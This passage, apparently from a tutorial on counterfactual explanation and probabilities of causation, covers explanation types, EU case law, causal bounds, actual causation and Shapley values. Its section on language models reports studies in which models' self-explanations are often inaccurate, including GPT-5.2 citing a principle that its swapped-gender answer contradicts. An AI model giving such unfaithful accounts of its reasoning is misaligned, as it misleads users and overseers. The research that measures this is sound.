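So far, every explanation has named new values that would change one person's result. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, show that this is only one of five types. Their example is a model that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
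|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

A necessary reason is something about the case that would change the decision if it were different, while a sufficient reason is something that would change the decision if it were present. Each can be global, applying to every case with a given decision, or local, applying to one case. Local sufficient reasons come in a strict and a lenient version, which Amgoud and Cooper call sceptical and credulous.

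| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | No case without these values gets this decision | Beach: hot |
| Local necessary | Replacing these values in this case with any others changes the decision | Mountain, for a climber on a mild day: mild |
| Global sufficient | No case with these values gets this decision | Against the mountain: freezing and climbing together |
| Local sufficient, sceptical | As above, and all the values are new to this case | Against the mountain, for a climber on a mild day: reading |
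| Local sufficient, credulous | Putting these new values into this case changes the decision | Against the cinema, for a reader on a freezing day: skiing |

The last example works only because the day is freezing. On a mild day, a skier also goes to the cinema. Nearly all existing methods, including that of Wachter and colleagues, produce explanations of this fifth type. For example, "income 40" holds for an applicant with a debt of 10 but not for one with a debt of 15.

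Amgoud and Cooper also list nine properties that one might want from a method and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible. All seven include the requirement that the method always finds an explanation. It cannot meet that requirement for every model and every case if its explanations must also

- be non-empty and contain only values shared by all cases with the same decision;
- consist of values the case has, such that replacing them with any others changes the decision;
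- consist of values the case lacks, such that no case with them gets the same decision;
- be non-empty and consist of values that the case both has and lacks;
- consist of values the case already has, such that putting them into the case changes the decision;
- be non-empty, consist of values the case has, and be the same for all cases with the same decision; or
- be non-empty, consist of values the case lacks, and be the same for all cases with the same decision.

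The fourth and fifth combinations are contradictions in terms, but the others rule out things that people might reasonably want. The reader on a freezing day illustrates the second. Changing the temperature, the activity or both is not certain to change the decision, so this case has no local necessary reason. For the third, imagine a light that is on when two switches are in the same position. Both are now down, so the light is on. Moving the first switch up turns it off, but "first switch up" does not guarantee that the light is off, because the second switch might also be up. The last combination explains why a bank cannot give everyone it refuses the same advice. "Reduce your debt to 5" does not help an applicant with an income of 25 who already has a debt of 5.

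Amgoud and Cooper cite psychological research in which people preferred short explanations, and conclude that necessary reasons suit people best when they exist. The necessary reason "because it was hot" covers every alternative at once, while the same decision has eight global sufficient reasons. But with numerical data, necessary reasons will often be missing. Our loan applicant has none, since an income of 31 or a debt of 9 would still have led to a refusal.

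The types also differ in how hard they are to verify. Rerunning the model once can confirm that a change alters the decision in this case. Confirming that no smaller change would alter it, or that a set of values rules out a decision in every case, can require a search that grows exponentially with the number of features, even with the model's complete formula.

### What European law requires

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wrote that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union recognised one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her little about how it reached this result, and what it did tell her suggested that her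 credit was very good.

The Court held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

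The judgment permits counterfactual explanations but does not oblige companies to provide them. The Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The judgment also requires that people be able to understand which of their data the company used, but a single counterfactual explanation names only the data it changes. The passage on different data concerns the result of the assessment, so "income 40" might satisfy a court even if raising the applicant's income to 40 would not secure the loan.

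### Asking a language model about itself

A language model can write its own counterfactual explanation when asked what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such explanations are true. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, predicted from a few facts whether a person had a high income, whether a house was expensive, or whether a patient had heart disease. The researchers ran every possible combination of the facts through each model, fewer than 2,000 per task, so they knew the smallest change that would have altered each prediction.

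When the researchers asked for any change that would alter the prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually much larger than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house available (five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet) in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little, and on the income task the share of explanations that worked fell from 97% to 36%. On average across the three tasks, the models found the smallest change about 15% of the time.

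In a separate test, o3 always identified the closest of four candidates, so poor arithmetic does not explain this, at least for the stronger models. The models' predictions also varied little. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed explanations failed under every wording. They also read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces and found no attempt by the model to predict its own answers. It discussed the decision as if another model had made it.

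In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama and Qwen models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own classifications would change. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. But a model can reverse a review's verdict by replacing "terrible" with "great", which requires understanding reviews more than understanding itself. The researchers also measured how much of the text the edits preserved, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked. Telling the models to identify the key evidence before editing made the edits smaller and a better match for human judgments of the evidence, so the explanations could look more convincing. But these edits changed the models' answers less often, so the explanations were less accurate.

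Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict the model's answers to changed inputs. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, set this task for both people and language models, with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used five language models as observers and asked them to predict the answers of 18 models, including some of the observers themselves, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from medicine, business and ethics. They measured the share of the possible improvement that an explanation delivered:

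(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict correctly 75% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the explanations reduce their errors by 0.05/0.25, or 20%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained real information about their behavior. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

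Researchers still disagree about whether a model knows anything about itself that an outsider could not learn. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped observers more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage. They trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, using records of experiments on the model itself or on the other model. Both kinds of training improved predictions equally. The two results could both be right, because the first concerns explanations that models write without special training and the second concerns yes-or-no predictions after training.

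When anyone can reproduce a behaviour, there is less need to rely on the model's own explanation of it. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated investigator that edits prompts and measures the effect, at a cost of $1–2 per investigation. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short program, giving the range of a function called randomNum as 2 to 9 when it was 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

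These are rates over many random draws, so strictly they describe a pattern. Here they are also almost enough to determine whether the renaming would have prevented a particular mistake. If the measured rates are exact, at most 1 in 26 of the original mistakes could still have occurred after the renaming, whatever the sampling rule.

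## What data about groups can establish about one case

A bank can rerun its model on a changed application, but the company can't rerun a delivery with the same weather and pedestrians. It can only use its records of other deliveries to judge whether the new software caused one robot's failure. Fleets A and B both fit the company's trial results, but the probability that the old software would have succeeded was one third in fleet A and two thirds in fleet B. The trial results are consistent with any probability from one third to 1. Other data can narrow that range, sometimes to a single number.

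### Necessity, sufficiency and both

Pearl defined three probabilities of causation in 1999. One is the probability of necessity, P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). For the failed robot, this is the chance that it would have succeeded with the old software.

The probability of sufficiency concerns a robot that ran the old software and succeeded. It is the probability that this robot would have failed with the new software:

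P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

The probability of necessity and sufficiency concerns any delivery, before anyone knows which software it ran or how it ended. It is the probability that the delivery would fail with the new software and succeed with the old:

P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0)

A customer suing over a lost parcel needs the probability of necessity. An operator deciding whether to update robots that do well on the old software needs the probability of sufficiency. Both probabilities depend on the share of deliveries that would fail only with the new software. These deliveries are called harmed, and those that would fail only with the old software are called helped.

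### From a trial to a range

Write h for the share of harmed deliveries. In the trial, 30% of deliveries failed with the new software and 20% with the old, so h determines the other three shares:

| Sort of delivery | Share |
|---|---|
| Fails only with the new software (harmed) | h |
| Fails with either | 0.30 − h |
| Fails only with the old software (helped) | h − 0.10 |
| Succeeds with either | 0.80 − h |

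No share can be negative, so h is between 0.10 and 0.30. The probability of necessity, h/0.30, is therefore between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of sufficiency, h/0.80, is between 1/8 and 3/8.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. Write PN for the probability of necessity and RR for the risk ratio, which is the failure rate with the suspected cause divided by the rate without it. Then

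max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, P(Y=0 | X=0) / P(Y=1 | X=1))

For the fleet, RR is 1.5 and the lower limit is 1 − 1/1.5 = 1/3. The fraction on the right is 0.80/0.30, which is more than 1, so the upper limit is 1. Tian and Pearl also proved that the limits are sharp, meaning that some population fits the data exactly at each end. No cleverer analysis of the same trial could narrow the range without a further assumption. At the lower end is fleet A, and at the upper end is another fleet, C:

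| Per 1,000 deliveries | Fleet A | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 100 | 300 |
| Fails with either | 200 | 0 |
| Helped | 0 | 200 |
| Succeeds with either | 700 | 500 |
| Probability of necessity | 1/3 | 1 |

In fleet C, the update causes every failure that happens under it and prevents every failure that would have happened under the old software.

The formula applies only if the case resembles the trial. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives the example of Ann, who takes an aspirin for a headache and recovers. In a trial on people like her, 30% recover with aspirin and 12% without, so the probability that the aspirin caused her recovery is at least 0.6. But Ann chose to take aspirin, while the people in the trial were assigned it at random. An onlooker may infer from her choice that her headache was unusually bad, and for that onlooker the people in the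 trial are no longer a fair comparison.

### Adding records of ordinary use

Suppose that the failed robot was not part of the trial, and that a dispatcher chose its software. Dispatchers may have had reasons for their choices that also affect the outcome. The trial alone then says nothing about this robot's probability of necessity, and neither do the dispatchers' records alone. Tian and Pearl showed that the two together can. Here are the records of 1,000 deliveries of the same kind as those in the trial:

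| Software chosen | Deliveries | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| New | 500 | 240 |
| Old | 500 | 160 |

In total, 400 deliveries failed. The trial shows that only 200 would have failed if all 1,000 had run the old software. That switch would change nothing for the deliveries that ran the old software anyway, so the 200 avoided failures must be among the 240 that happened with the new software. The probability of necessity is therefore at least 200/240, or 5/6. In symbols,

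PN ≥ [P(Y=1) − P(Y₀=1)] / P(X=1, Y=1) = (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.24 = 5/6

The upper limit is the smaller of 1 and

[P(Y₀=0) − P(X=0, Y=0)] / P(X=1, Y=1) = (0.80 − 0.34) / 0.24

which is more than 1, so the range is 5/6 to 1. The company can now rule out fleet A, in which no more than 300 deliveries in 1,000 can fail, however badly the dispatchers choose.

Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over the death of a Mr. A, who took a drug to relieve a symptom of his disease. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 without it, and the manufacturer argues that such a small difference clears the drug. But among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users died and 28 of every 1,000 non-users. In a group of 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users, 28 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug, at the trial's death rate without it. The non-users who died account for all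 28, so for some reason every patient who would have died without the drug had avoided it. Both users who died would therefore have lived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 1. The trial's risk ratio alone would have given a lower limit of only 12.5% for that probability.

Mr. B has survived without the drug and is thinking of starting it. His risk is a probability of sufficiency, the probability that someone who did not take the drug and lived would have died if they had taken it. This is a different quantity from the 0.2% death rate among users and the 1.6% rate in the trial, because neither rate is specific to people who lived without the drug. The combined data put his risk between 0.2% and 3.1%.

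### Recording what differs between cases

The company could also look for whatever distinguishes the harmed deliveries from the helped ones. Suppose the trial's logs include the light:

| | New software fails | Old software fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bright light (half of deliveries) | 60% | 0% |
| Dim light (the other half) | 0% | 40% |

The average failure rates are still 30% and 20%. But the old software never fails in bright light, so a robot that failed there with the new software would certainly have succeeded with the old, and the probability of necessity for that failure is exactly 1. The company has fleet C, in which the new software harms 30% of deliveries and helps 20%. If the dispatchers used the new software mostly in bright light, that would also explain their poor results. The company could avoid every failure by using the old software in bright light and the new software the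 rest of the time.

Such records help even if nobody knows the light, or its equivalent, in the case at hand. In an example from Dawid, Musio and Murtas, a treatment raises the recovery rate from 12% to 60% in one half of the population and lowers it from 24% to 12% in the other. Overall, it doubles the rate from 18% to 36%, which puts the probability of necessity for a recovered patient between 0.5 and 1. If 100 people are treated, 50 from each half, 36 recover. Of these, 30 are from the first half, where only 6 would have recovered untreated. At least 24 of the 36 therefore recovered because of the treatment, which raises the lower limit to 2/3 for a patient from an unknown half. The lower limit is 0.8 for a patient known to be from the first half and 0 for one known to be from the second.

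Data on an intermediate step can reduce the upper limit. Suppose aspirin cures headaches only by triggering some reaction in the body, which happens in 25% of people who take it and 2.5% of people who don't. Suppose also that 90% of people who have the reaction recover, compared with 10% of people who don't. These figures give the same recovery rates as Ann's trial. Of 1,000 people who take aspirin, 225 recover with the reaction and 75 without it. Aspirin can have helped almost none of the 75, because it could only have done so by preventing the reaction. The upper limit for Ann falls from 1 to 0.76, even if nobody knows whether she had the reaction.

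Learning more about a person can also move the answer outside the earlier range. *Causes of Effects* (Mueller, Li and Pearl, 2021) describes a vaccine that benefits between 27.5% and 50% of a population, meaning that these people would survive with it and die without it. It benefits 55–75% of people of one ancestry and at most 25% of the rest. These figures are consistent because the range of 27.5–50% applies to a person whose ancestry is unknown.

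The difference can be very large. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that checks the credit of 90% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, and rejects everyone it does not check. Half of all applicants have bad credit. The bank refuses Alice, who has bad credit. Would it have given her the loan if she had been a man?

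- Among all women whom the bank refuses, the probability is 0.43. Many have good credit and would have needed only the check.
- Among refused women with bad credit, it is 0.045. As a man, Alice would have had a 90% chance of a check and, after failing it, a 5% chance that a loan officer would approve the loan anyway.

Both figures are exact because Urbaniak and colleagues wrote the bank's rules themselves. A court that applied the figure for all refused women to Alice would overstate hers almost tenfold. Even 0.045 is an average over women with bad credit, only some of whom the bank checked.

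### Assuming that nobody is helped

Under monotonicity, the new software never prevents a failure, so no delivery is helped. In the table of shares, h − 0.10 is then 0, h is 0.10, and the probability of necessity is exactly 1/3. Under this assumption, and if the exposure is as good as random, the lower limit becomes the answer:

PN = 1 − 1/RR

Epidemiologists call the right-hand side the attributable fraction among the exposed, the net share of their bad outcomes that would disappear without the exposure. Withdrawing the new software from fleet C would reduce failures by a third, from 300 to 200 per 1,000, because it would prevent 300 failures and cause 200 others. The probability of necessity depends only on the 300 prevented failures.

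Data can refute monotonicity but not confirm it. If the new software never prevents a failure, then any mixture of the two versions must have a failure rate between 20% and 30%. The dispatchers' rate was 40%, so either the new software prevents some failures or the dispatchers' deliveries were of a different kind from those in the trial. A rate of 25% would have been compatible with monotonicity, but also with fleet C.

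A weaker assumption is that deliveries that fail under one version of the software are at least as likely as other deliveries to fail under the other version. At least 20% of the failures under the new software would then have happened under the old one too, so the range for a robot in the trial becomes 1/3 to 0.8. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) uses assumptions of this kind for outcomes measured on a scale, such as a delay in minutes, and finds that they can narrow the range substantially. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2026) uses data on personal characteristics and intermediate steps to derive narrower ranges for causes and outcomes with several categories.

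### Why a doubled risk is the wrong test

The civil courts' "but for" test requires a probability of necessity above 0.5. Since 1 − 1/RR exceeds 0.5 when RR exceeds 2, courts have often required evidence that the exposure at least doubled the risk. With no confounding, a doubled risk is enough. But Dawid, Musio and Murtas point out that a smaller increase does not rule out a probability above 0.5, because 1 − 1/RR is only a lower limit. The new software raises the failure rate by a factor of 1.5, so a court that insisted on doubling would dismiss every customer's claim, even in fleet C, where every claim is justified.

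The size of a risk is also a poor guide to what caused a particular case. According to *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (Musio and Dawid, 2023), a 20-year-old man has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of developing myocarditis after a particular COVID-19 vaccine, but if he does develop it, the probability that the vaccine caused it is at least 0.97.

In France, hundreds of people took legal action against the maker of benfluorex, a diabetes drug that many had used to suppress their appetite. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2016), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, cite a study of more than a million diabetic patients. Those who took the drug had 3.1 times the risk of being hospitalized with valvular heart disease. If the users and non-users were otherwise comparable, the probability of necessity for a user with the disease would be at least 1 − 1/3.1, or 68%. With a ratio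 of 2.4, the lower end of the study's confidence interval, it would be at least 58%.

The condition that the groups are comparable matters a great deal. Musio and Dawid construct a population in two equal halves:

| | Exposed | Ill if exposed | Ill if not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Second half | 20% | 20% | 80% |

Of 1,000 exposed people, 800 are from the first half. Exposure raises the number of these 800 who fall ill from 160 to 640, so it causes at least 480 of the 680 illnesses among the exposed. The probability of necessity is therefore between 0.71 and 1, and the plaintiff should win. An expert who ignored the two halves would see that 68% of both exposed and unexposed people fall ill, which gives a risk ratio of 1. The expert would then put the probability of necessity at no more than 0.47, and the plaintiff would lose.

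Even a correct analysis may not lead to a verdict. Dawid, Musio and Murtas acknowledge the difficulty for a judge who learns that the probability of causation lies between 0.4 and 0.8, because causation could then be either more or less likely than not.

### Dawid's objection and Pearl's reply

Philip Dawid objects that no observation could show whether such a probability is right for an individual. We can compare a forecast that Ann has a 30% chance of recovering with what happens to people like her. But once she has taken the aspirin and recovered, nobody can see what would have happened without it, and the same is true of everyone else in the data. Dawid concludes that people choosing a treatment should do without counterfactuals. He accepts that a court cannot do without them, but he and Musio argue that its answer will be partly arbitrary.

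Someone has to choose the alternative world to compare with the actual one. When American states sued tobacco companies for concealing the dangers of smoking, they sought to recover the extra cost to their health services. The companies could reply that better-informed people would have smoked less, lived longer and cost the health services more. Courts have usually refused to hear this defence. They compare the actual world with one in which people live exactly as long as they did but in better health. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg regard this choice as a matter of policy as much as science.

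Dawid also doubts that a person has a fixed response to a treatment, since aspirin might work for the same person on Monday and fail on Tuesday. He proposed a model in which some chance events occur independently in the actual and the alternative world. If the deliveries in the fleet differed only in such chance events, a robot that failed with the new software would have had the usual 80% chance of succeeding with the old software. 80% is within the trial's range of 1/3 to 1, but the trial data fit every other value in that range equally well.

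In the invented lawsuit, the manufacturer dismisses counterfactuals as "purely metaphysical", and Tian and Pearl respond by calculating from two ordinary datasets that the drug killed Mr. A. This is an effective reply to anyone who thinks data cannot bear on the question at all, but the example is unusually favourable. Its conclusion implies that patients who want the drug and do not get it never die, which an experiment could check without comparing two outcomes for one person. When the data only narrow the probability of causation to a range, no such check is available for the values inside it.

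Tian and Pearl also point out that some counterfactuals amount to predictions. To find Mr. B's risk, one could recruit people who have survived without the drug, give it to them and count the deaths. This works if their susceptibility stays the same. Tian and Pearl consider that assumption reasonable for a patient's genes and for the faults of a physical device, but less so for an economy. Dawid and Musio would expect responses to vary from one occasion to the next. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether background factors persist, and the answer can differ between systems. An engineer who can restore a program's exact state and random draws does not have to assume persistence.

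### Harm that an average hides

Suppose a treatment saves 30% of patients and kills 20%. A trial would show only that it reduces deaths by 10 percentage points. Should a doctor who knew that it kills 20% decide differently?

Mueller and colleagues argue that averages can mislead decisions about individuals. In one example, a scarce vaccine raises survival from 37% to 57% among people over 60 and from 45% to 55% among younger people, so the older group seems to come first. But adding records of who chose vaccination might show that the vaccine benefits between 20% and 40% of the older group and between 40% and 55% of the younger. If the aim is to reach those most likely to benefit, the younger group should come first.

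The average effect is the share who benefit minus the share who are harmed. If at least 40% of the younger group benefit and their survival rate rises by only 10 points, the vaccine must kill at least 30% of them. A hundred doses would save a net 20 lives among the old and 10 among the young, so prioritizing the young because more of them benefit would save 10 fewer lives.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call Pearl and his colleagues' approach "dangerously misguided". Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, consider what happens if doctors take "first, do no harm" to mean that a death caused by treatment is worse than a death that treatment could have prevented. If deaths caused by treatment count double, a treatment that saves 30% of patients and kills 20% scores 30 − (2 × 20) = −10, so the doctor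 withholds it and ten more patients in every hundred die. Defenders of the rule can reply that not all deaths are morally equal, but Sarvet and Stensrud answer that nobody will ever know which patients the treatment killed and which would have died anyway, so nobody can judge the policy by its results.

Mueller and Pearl responded with an example in which, they argued, only counterfactual reasoning reveals the danger. In a trial, a treatment reduces deaths among men by 28 percentage points. Adding records of men who chose for themselves shows that it would kill 21% of them. In their *Rejoinder* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud found the same danger in the same data by using ordinary averages. They divided the men by what they would have chosen:

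| | Share of men | Die if treated | Die if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose treatment | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Would decline it | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| All men | 100% | 51% | 79% |

Treatment raises the death rate by 70 points among the men who would decline it. They make up 30% of all the men, and 70% of 30% is the 21%. The table also gives doctors a reason to ask each man what he wants and follow his answer, since 30% of the men would then die, compared with 51% if everyone were treated.

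Sarvet and Stensrud proved that the agreement is general. When trial data and records of free choices come from the same population, they establish that a treatment kills some individuals if and only if they establish that it raises the death rate among those who would choose it or among those who would decline it. So detecting harm from these data does not require counterfactuals. But the theorem does not settle how much weight the harm should have. Two doctors can accept it and still disagree about the treatment that saves 30% of patients and kills 20%, if neither can tell in advance which patients it would save and which it would kill.

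## Choosing among several causes of one event

Sometimes none of an event's causes passes the "but for" test. If the robot's dirty camera and outdated map would each have stopped it alone, the probability of necessity is 0 for each fault, because the other would still have stopped the robot. More data would not change this, because both probabilities are 0 even when every equation and background factor is known. The robot's owner still wants to know what to repair.

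The test can also count too many things as causes. A forest fire would not have happened without oxygen, but nobody investigating the fire would report oxygen as its cause. Researchers have dealt with the first problem by amending the test and with the second by grading the causes.

### Actual causes

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of "actual cause", meaning a cause of one particular event, in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, made it simpler and stricter. In this version, a fact or set of facts X = x is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

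1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that changing X while holding those variables at their actual values would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

Write C = 1 for the dirty camera, M = 1 for the outdated map and F = 1 for the failure. Either fault is enough, so

F ← C or M

The dirty camera meets condition 1 but not condition 2, because if C changes to 0, M is still 1 and so is F. The outdated map fails condition 2 for the same reason. The pair of faults meets condition 2, because changing both gives F = 0, and condition 3, because changing only one does not. So the pair is the cause, and each fault is only part of it. If the failure had required both faults (F ← C and M), each would pass the "but for" test and be a cause by itself.

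Holding other variables fixed matters most when one cause gets in ahead of another. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was perfect, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw. The robot is in the same position if the camera stops it at the first kerb, before it reaches the street that is wrong on the map. To represent this, the model needs a variable K for being stopped by the camera and a variable L for being stopped by the map:

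K ← C
L ← M and not K
F ← K or L

In this delivery, K was 1 and L was 0. If we hold L at 0 and change C to 0, then K and F are both 0, so the dirty camera is a cause. If we instead change M to 0, the camera still stops the robot, whichever variables we hold at their actual values, so the outdated map is not a cause.

The two earlier versions also allowed other variables to take values they did not actually have, within limits. Each of two sufficient faults therefore counted as a cause, but so did some less plausible causes. In one of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. Under the earlier versions, the antidote is a cause of the man's survival, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. Under the 2015 version, the antidote is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's decision.

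All three versions depend on the choice of variables. For the robot that either fault would have stopped, we can add variables that record whether the robot stopped because of the camera alone, the map alone or both. If we hold "camera alone" and "map alone" at 0 and clean the camera, "both" becomes 0 and the robot does not fail. The dirty camera is then a full cause instead of part of one. Halpern considers this an advantage, because a model that includes such variables is for people who care how the failure came about. But two engineers who agree on every fact can disagree about the cause if they choose different variables. Halpern also writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, so he defends his by how well it handles examples.

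One of those examples is a lawsuit waiting to happen. Company A dumps 100 kg of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. The cause depends on how much it takes to kill them:

| Lethal amount | Cause under the 2015 definition |
|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B, each by itself |
| 80 kg | A only |
| 50 kg | A and B as a pair |

In the middle row, courts would usually still want to treat B as a contributor. Halpern suggests handling such cases with degrees of responsibility and blame.

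### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, grade a cause by how far the actual situation was from one in which that cause would have been decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

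Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. One voter's choice becomes decisive only if five others switch sides, which makes the vote 6–5. So k, the number of other votes that must change, is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6–5 to begin with, k is 0 for each of the six winning voters, and each has a degree of 1. Their degrees add up to 6, so they are not shares of a total. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) cites evidence that people allocate responsibility in roughly this way.

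For the robot, each fault has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 if either was enough to cause the failure and 1 if the failure required both. The degree distinguishes these situations even though the Shapley values calculated earlier were 1/2 in both. It can also measure how well a system tolerates faults. If any one of three components can do a job, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system can lose any two of them.

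Like the verdict about causes, the degree depends on the model. In a model that records only who threw a rock, Suzy's degree is 1/2, because her throw matters only if Billy's is removed. In a model that also records whose rock hit the bottle, her degree is 1, because her throw matters even with Billy's left in place, as long as his rock is held at "did not hit". Someone who objects that Billy never misses can rule out the case where he alone throws and his rock does not hit, and her degree returns to 1/2.

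Blame also depends on what a person knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility over the situations that the person thought possible before acting, weighted by their probabilities. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and none of them knows which rifle holds the only live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor who did not know of a drug's fatal side effect has a degree of blame of 0 for a death it caused. A lawyer might argue that the doctor should have known, and calculate the blame from what a competent doctor would have believed.

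Neither measure helps us choose between the lightning and the oxygen when explaining the forest fire. Both were necessary, so both have a degree of responsibility of 1. That degree is based on the number of changes that would have made a cause decisive, not on how unusual the cause was.

### Comparing the case with a typical one

Lee and colleagues account for rarity by changing the comparison. Instead of comparing the robot with one that has no faults, they compare it with a robot drawn at random from the fleet. For any set S of variables, they calculate

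v(S) = average of [actual outcome − outcome if the variables in S had the random robot's values]

This is a counterfactual because the background factors of the original delivery stay the same. The counterfactual Shapley values are the Shapley values computed from this v.

Suppose 10% of robots have a dirty camera and 50% have an outdated map, independently of each other. Our robot had both faults and failed.

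| | Failure requires both faults | Either fault is enough |
|---|---|---|
| v(camera) | 0.90 | 0 |
| v(map) | 0.50 | 0 |
| v(camera and map) | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Shapley value of the camera | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| Shapley value of the map | 0.275 | 0.225 |

In the first column, borrowing another robot's camera prevents the failure 90% of the time, and borrowing its map prevents it 50% of the time. The dirty camera gets the higher value because it is the rarer fault. In the second column, the robot succeeds only if the other robot has neither fault, so the two faults get equal values.

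Lee and colleagues set three requirements for any method that scores variables in this way. The first, causal admissibility, is that a variable must score zero if changing it could not have changed the outcome in any case that fits the evidence, whatever values the other variables took. Methods based on averages can violate this requirement. In one example, one person in ten gets a flu shot, which never causes flu and lowers the risk of catching it from 91% to 1%. Alice got the shot and caught flu anyway. The shot's Shapley value computed from average outcomes is −0.81, the difference between the risk with the shot (1%) and the risk in the whole population (82%). But because the shot never causes flu, Alice would have caught flu without it too, so the shot's counterfactual Shapley value is 0.

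A method that gave every variable a score of zero would satisfy the first requirement. The second requirement, explanatory power, is therefore that a variable must get a non-zero score whenever any admissible method would give it one. Counterfactual Shapley values satisfy this for almost all models. They fail only when a variable's positive and negative effects cancel exactly, and reporting the variance of the effects alongside their average handles those cases. The third requirement, normality, is that a cause must score higher if it becomes rarer while its effects stay the same. Lee and colleagues base this requirement on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people prefer abnormal causes when explaining an event.

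These values are as hard to learn from data as the probability of necessity. With a single yes-or-no cause and a yes-or-no outcome, both of which occurred,

counterfactual Shapley value = P(cause absent) × probability of necessity

In the delivery trial, half the robots ran the old software, and the probability of necessity for the failed robot was between 1/3 and 1. The new software's value is therefore between 1/6 and 1/2. Lee and colleagues also prove that records of yes-or-no variables, without experiments or causal assumptions, do not narrow the range at all.

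They tested the values on Color MNIST, a set of coloured images of handwritten digits. They made the hue depend strongly on the digit and gave lower digits paler colours, with every zero white. One classifier learned from the coloured images. The other converted each image to greyscale first, so hue could not affect its answers. For the first classifier, hue should matter unless the digit is a zero, because changing the hue of a white digit has no effect.

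| Shapley values based on | Greyscale classifier: score of hue | Colour classifier: score of hue for zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Observed associations | Same as for the colour classifier | Same as for the greyscale classifier |
| Interventions | Zero | Not zero |
| Counterfactuals | Zero | A range that includes zero |

Only the counterfactual values matched expectations in every case. But the researchers built the images so that they would know the right answers, and the zeros mean only that the method could not rule out that hue had no effect.

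A second test used a classifier that judged whether the mouth was open in photographs of faces. One photograph showed Ryan Gosling smiling with his mouth closed. In the researchers' model of the data, a smile can open a mouth but never close it, and they had trained the classifier on data in which smiling and open mouths were unrelated. The smile should therefore not have contributed to the answer "closed". Its counterfactual value was indistinguishable from zero, while the other two methods gave it a positive value.

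### Tracing an outlier to its source

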